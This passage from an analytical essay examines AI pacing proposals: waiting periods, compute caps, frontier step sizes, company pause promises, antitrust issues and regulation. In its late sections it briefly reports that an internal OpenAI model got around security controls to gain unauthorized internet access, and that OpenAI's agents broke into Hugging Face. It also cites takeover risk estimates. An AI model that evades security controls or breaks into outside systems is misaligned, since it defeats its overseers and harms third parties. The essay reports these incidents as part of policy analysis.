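The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. He considers even the 14-day wait worthwhile, partly as practice, but recommends a wait of more than 90 days.

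In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same simulation through to superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

A limit on computing power has a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of explosive progress by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows progress at once while the waiting period has more long-term benefits.

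### Why six weeks costs only a few days

While Anthropic delays the training run, its staff, chips and existing models can keep improving its methods, so the run that starts in January can use techniques that were not ready in November. The next model arrives later, but it should also be better. The main thing Anthropic can't recover is the help this model would have given its researchers in the meantime.

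A simple formula gives an idea of how much that help is worth. If researchers have to work with an older model for *w* days, they lose

*w* × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new one)

If the new model would make research 6% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days. The simulation is much more detailed than this calculation, but a loss of two or three days is plausible if the next model would speed up research only slightly.

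In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover give another reason to expect a small effect. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a company could build one without a new pretraining run.

Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. One possible reason is that training happens in stages, and Anthropic can't begin the later ones, or learn from the run's mistakes, until pretraining is well under way.

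### Is six weeks a lot?

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are only months apart. A rough check is possible with the ECI, on which the frontier has recently risen 14 points a year. At that pace, six weeks of progress is 14 × 42/365, or about 1.6 points. Most gaps between close rivals are larger. For example, GPT-6 Astra came out two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, and Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind the leaders.

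But in a very close race, 1.6 points can determine who leads. In June, Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by only 0.8 points. Developers have set a new record about every seven weeks, so a rival could easily set one during Anthropic's delay. Anthropic may also gain more in six weeks than the average pace suggests. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At 28 ECI points a year, Anthropic would gain 3.2 points in six weeks.

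The two or three days in Lifland's result are worth only about a tenth of a point. The 1.6-point figure assumes that Anthropic makes up none of the lost time, whereas in the simulation it makes up nearly all of it. If the truth is in between, as AI Impacts expects, Anthropic could be more than a point behind its original schedule next spring and almost back on it a year later. Amodei would then be right that the delay matters in the current race, and Lifland would also be right that it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

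### Häggström's objection to the 14-day wait

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day waiting period hopelessly short. He calculates that if Anthropic loses control of its AI after six more generations of Claude, and nobody makes any progress during the waits, the policy gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50, and that the company should stop the car whatever its competitors do.

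Even 84 days is probably too many, because research continues with the older model. Suppose that each new model takes 64 days of work at today's research speed, and that each one doubles the speed once researchers can use it. A developer would finish its models on these days:

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait, older models still in use | Research stops for 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
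| 2 | 96 | 103 | 110 |
| 3 | 112 | 126 | 140 |
| 4 | 120 | 141 | 162 |
| 5 | 124 | 149 | 180 |
| 6 | 126 | 156 | 196 |
| 7 | 127 | 160 | 211 |

Six waits delay the seventh model by 33 days, compared with 84 days if all research stops. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is close to the 33 days, but partly by luck, because progress accelerates much more sharply in the example than in a typical run of the simulation.

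The first three waits each added a delay of seven days, as the formula predicts. Later ones added less, because the developer starts finishing new models before the wait for an earlier one is over. A similar effect may explain why, in the simulation, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days if the wait is 14 days long, but by only 2.1 if it is 60.

If each model made research only 10% faster, a 14-day wait would set research back by only 1.3 days. The policy therefore slows research little while humans still determine the pace, and more as AI takes over the work. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of its nine-month version, since the wait would slow progress most in the fast and dangerous scenarios. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would also have less reason to object.

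### One company or all of them

All of these results are arrival dates, so the effect on step size needs a separate calculation.

Even the date when white-collar work is automated depends on which companies adopt the 14-day wait. Suppose Anthropic would have automated this work ten days before its nearest rival. If only Anthropic keeps up the wait and it finishes four weeks late, the rival gets there first, and automation arrives only ten days later than it would have. If Anthropic was not going to be first, its wait doesn't change the date unless it also slows the rival.

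For the pretraining delay, suppose the best public model scores 100, Anthropic plans to release a model that scores 103, and a rival will release one that scores 104 four weeks later. Suppose also that a company gains the full 1.6 points if it uses a six-week delay to improve its model.

| Who delays by six weeks | First frontier step | Second frontier step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 (Anthropic) | 1 (rival) |
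| Anthropic, same model | 4 (rival) | 0 (Anthropic) |
| Anthropic, improved model | 4 (rival) | 0.6 (Anthropic) |
| Both, same models | 3 (Anthropic) | 1 (rival) |
| Both, improved models | 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1 (rival) |

Anthropic's delay makes the largest step bigger here because it removes the intermediate model. If the rival's model scored 102 instead, the same delay would make the largest step smaller. The rival would raise the frontier by two points and Anthropic would then raise it by one, instead of Anthropic raising it by three at once. So the effect of one company's delay depends on what its rivals are about to release, which the company usually doesn't know.

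If everyone delays, the order stays the same and the public gets six more weeks to prepare. The step at the end may be somewhat larger, because the companies keep improving their methods during the delay, but after six weeks the extra jump would be small. Larsen and colleagues raise this overhang problem for a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common limits based partly on how well pretrained models predict text. They add that rivals could steal the unused methods. They still favor the proposal, because the time gained may be worth more than the time lost to faster progress later, and because developers could lift the limits gradually.

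The 14-day wait barely affects step size at the current pace. A company that gains 14 points a year on the ECI and releases a model every three months takes steps of about 3.5 points. If each model speeds up research by 10%, the wait makes each step about 0.05 points smaller, a difference far too small for the ECI to detect. A 90-day wait would make each step about 0.3 points smaller. These steps are nearly the same size whether one company waits or all do.

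Acceleration as sharp as in the seven-model example makes a big difference. Suppose Anthropic waits and an equally advanced rival doesn't. On day 127 the rival finishes its seventh model, while Anthropic has finished only its third. The rival then takes all the later frontier steps, and they are exactly as large as if Anthropic had never waited.

If both developers wait, the steps are more spread out. In the ten days ending with its seventh model, a developer finishes two models if it waits and four if it doesn't. If companies released their best model every ten days, waiting would mean the public had to absorb two generations of progress at a time instead of four.

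Waiting creates its own overhang, because the developer already has a stronger model than the one it uses for research. On day 149 of the example, the developer has just finished its fifth model but is still doing research with its third. If it abandoned the policy that day, its research would immediately go four times as fast. A company that waits alone would be most tempted to do this just as a rival overtakes it, and two companies could then take large steps instead of one.

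The rule's effect also depends on its wording. Anthropic's wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so the company has to decide which improvements count. If it exempted small ones, it could make a long series of them without ever waiting. annawang (2026) prevents this in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger another wait.

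annawang also considered a stricter rule, under which a developer could not even train the next version during the wait, but rejected it. One reason was the overhang of unused methods. The other was that developers would set aside fewer versions for testing, since each one would hold up their training. A rule meant to make developers more careful could therefore lead them to take larger steps between tests.

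## What AI companies say and promise about acting alone

Anthropic argued that a developer that pauses alone can make the world less safe, and nine months later it delayed its next model on its own. Such policies and statements are evidence of how AI companies expect their rivals to respond to restraint. The companies know each other well, since they hire each other's staff and study each other's models. But the belief that nobody can slow down alone is also convenient for a company that would rather not. A written promise to stop is better evidence than a speech, because critics can quote it later. An actual delay is better evidence than either, because it costs the company money.

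### Promises to stop

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for, according to Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

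From October 2024, Anthropic's old policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A reader of the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* nevertheless called the change to the new policy massive, because Anthropic had presented the old one as unconditional.

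According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps the company's existing safeguards but turns some future ones, such as very strong protection against theft of its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

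Anthropic also kept a conditional commitment to delay. TIME reported in February that the company would delay development if its leaders believed it was ahead in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* objects that Anthropic's own leadership decides whether both conditions hold. The first condition also limits how long a delay can last. For example, if Anthropic is six points ahead and its closest rival gains two points a month, Anthropic loses its lead after three months and no longer has to wait.

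The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework retained the company's promise to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level, the higher of two danger levels, until strong safeguards were in place. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an August 2026 letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this promise, along with similar ones by Meta and Anthropic, and told the companies to act on them. OpenAI's framework also has an exception that lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the danger. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's.

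Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them. Whether the company adopts them may therefore depend on what other developers do.

Three leading developers' policies include exceptions in case a rival is careless. Exceptions are easy to add, so they don't prove that the developers think such a rival is likely. But if one company drops its safeguards, the exceptions let the others weaken theirs too.

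These promises also concern safeguards and don't limit the size of a capability step. If a company kept its steps small, its rivals would be matching something it had never promised to do.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI had to act on its promise in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI paused some work on its upcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, describes plans to secure the company's research environments and monitor its models' reasoning more closely. By September 11, five weeks after the pause became public, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra.

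Resuming work was consistent with the promise if the new safeguards were good enough, which outsiders could not easily check. Either way, the pause was short, and Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI to finish. It released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and Astra then passed it by about two points on the ECI. Without Fable 5.1, Astra would have advanced the frontier by three or four points instead.

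### Does good practice spread?

The main reason to expect rivals to match one company's restraint is still Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that good practice spreads through published methods, recruits and customers. Amodei claims that Anthropic can thereby make every company's models less risky than they would be if Anthropic did not exist. When he describes how recruits spread a practice, he calls it only "X", so readers can't check which practices rivals adopted. A rival may also show interest in a practice without adopting it.

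There is some public evidence that companies copy each other. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in 2025. As these policies spread, so did the promise to stop, and OpenAI and Meta still had theirs when Anthropic dropped its own. Six months later, OpenAI had to act on such a promise.

A second example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with an employee's access who checks whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to this practice in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, called for similar steps across the industry. On December 3, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end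 of the year. The practice may be spreading, though with government encouragement.

Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes that others will build on this. He considers the older scaling policies too focused on the release of finished models. If others adopt safety cases, the practice will affect the most advanced models inside companies, which most release rules don't cover.

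All of these practices cost little compared with selling a weaker model. OpenAI only partly followed Anthropic's more expensive decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. Rivals seem much more willing to copy documents and inspections than to give up sales.

Amodei concedes that a leader also speeds up the field, and adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still have some influence. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic could influence others from second place, it has less reason to race for first. He thinks the company encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that its safety standards are far too low to justify this tradeoff. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turned down.

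The Center for AI Safety criticized Anthropic more broadly in a November 2026 statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the dropped promise to pause. Their criticism of Anthropic's reliability is fair, because rivals have little reason to trust the next promise from a company that dropped one when they kept going. The broader charge depends on how fast rivals would have advanced without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

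A leading developer that advances at full pace in small steps keeps its influence over rivals and also makes their steps at the frontier smaller, though the frontier moves faster. If the size of steps is the only concern, influencing rivals and speeding up the field need not conflict.

### Calls for a common slowdown

In July 2026, AI company employees, including chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but does not ask for a slowdown to begin at once. In a personal comment, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, said that pacing would work only internationally. John Schulman,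 chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

The signatories are well placed to know the pressure inside their companies, and many would presumably lose money in a slowdown. But they gave up little by signing, and their employers didn't necessarily object. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories also mean different things by "pacing". Policy writer Dean Ball, who signed, means a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to Mowshowitz.

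In June, Anthropic called for an international way to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on arms control for intermediate-range missiles. It said the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts the call was sincere and suspects Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to keep going at full speed.

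*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed Amodei's essay of September 12 within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was a bid for regulation that favored them.

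The evidence from the following months is mixed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. But Google made its nine-point jump to Gemini 4 Argon in October, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models too. The companies had probably done much of the work on these models before the essay, so the releases don't prove that the endorsements were empty.

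OpenAI's delay is also weak evidence about whether restraint spreads, because a security failure at OpenAI prompted it. Altman said that an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, had also forced a pause in training. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, though agreement with rivals might be difficult. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. When chips are scarce, a company gives up less by delaying a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

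Anthropic's delay in November came after OpenAI's, and no rival is known to have announced a matching one by December 5. OpenAI responded on the day of Anthropic's announcement with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and praised competition for preventing a concentration of power. Their response supports a common limit later but commits OpenAI to very little now.

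Some critics think a developer should stop now whether or not others agree. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who argues that developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Irving thinks the situation is so dangerous that capabilities research is irrational for everyone, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for the next to stop. He would still prefer an industry agreement, and a law or treaty even more, but fears these could take years.

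Irving's argument depends on rivals seeing the same danger. A halt by one company can then remove their reason to race, as in some of the formal models. Rivals who don't see the danger will take the next step anyway. Mowshowitz wasn't ready to agree with Irving in August, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

### Competition law

Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledges that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Competition law generally lets a company delay its own product but not agree with rivals that they will all delay theirs. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal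 agreement.

Altman replied to Amodei that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. He is right about auditors and safety cases, which each company can adopt on its own. A shared timetable for training or releasing models is harder to arrange without an exemption or a law, but a company that will hold back only when its rivals do needs such a timetable.

Policy analyst Samuel Hammond proposes a way around this, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make certain voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust claims. Hammond would use it to create an industry group that funds independent evaluators and enforces coordinated delays.

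His reason is the size of the steps. Human delays used to leave time between models for testing and adaptation, and he wants to replace those delays with artificial "buffers". Once AI does all AI research, he expects at least one jump a day as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, about six points on the ECI.

### Rules for everyone

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating AI much as aviation is regulated. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pass outside tests for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. That would limit steps on the public frontier but not on the inside frontier, since a company could still use a blocked model to build its successor. The Associated Press reports that by November Amodei was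 also calling for rules that could block training.

The AI Futures Project proposes several rules for how companies operate internally. The simplest is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A longer-lasting version would reserve 70% of computing power for customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capabilities research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, because a company gains little from secretly improving its models if its competitors can read how it did it. Auditors would also have to stop companies from buying training data that customers had generated with the companies' models.

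Even a complete pause would leave an overhang. The group notes that companies could prepare training data in advance and that human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The size of the step afterward depends on how the government ends the pause. If it holds every company at 120 points for a year and then raises the limit to 132, several companies may be ready to jump twelve points at once. If it instead raises the limit by one point a month, and at least one company stays close to the limit, no legal frontier step can be much larger than a point.

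The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit risk directly. As an illustration, the group suggests allowing each company about a 1% risk per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies, the total risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. If one company reduced its risk to zero and the other two changed nothing, the total over the same period would still be 29%. The group calls its limit enormously high, but thinks racing at full speed would carry a 75% risk.

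Amodei wrote in September that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down before Chinese projects pull ahead. If the lead is *L* months and the spillover to Chinese developers is *s*, American companies can fall behind schedule by about *L*/(1 − *s*) months before they lose the lead. Amodei estimates the lead at six to twelve months at most, which would allow a delay of at most the same length with no spillover, or at most 10 to 20 months with a spillover of 0.4. American rules could therefore at best just provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and probably couldn't unless China slows down too.

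The United States and China have so far taken only small steps toward an agreement. Amodei mentions a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The AI Futures Project proposes a policy under which the United States could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones and loosen them if China sped up. This would give China a reason to cooperate only if each side could check what the other was doing.

Each proposal closes different routes around a cautious developer:

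| Measure | Does it restrain American rivals? | Chinese rivals? | Models kept in-house? | Open-weight releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among American companies | Members only | No | Only with inspections | Members' models only |
| US power to block releases | Yes | No | No | American models only |
| US waiting period or research cap | Yes | Slightly, by leaving less to copy | Only with inspections | Slightly, for the same reason |
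| Agreement with China on training limits | Yes | Yes | Only with inspections in both countries | Future Chinese and American models |

The spread of AI capabilities through open weights is the hardest kind to stop. The United States can forbid its own companies from publishing model weights, but most of the best downloadable models come from China. An agreement that limited training in both countries would also hold back future open-weight models, but people could keep improving the models they had already downloaded.

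A limit based on computing power also gets weaker as training methods improve. If better algorithms make the same computing power 2.8 times as effective each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, then in three years a developer could match a model trained at today's limit with about 1/22 of the computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they did, it would cover more companies and universities in more countries.
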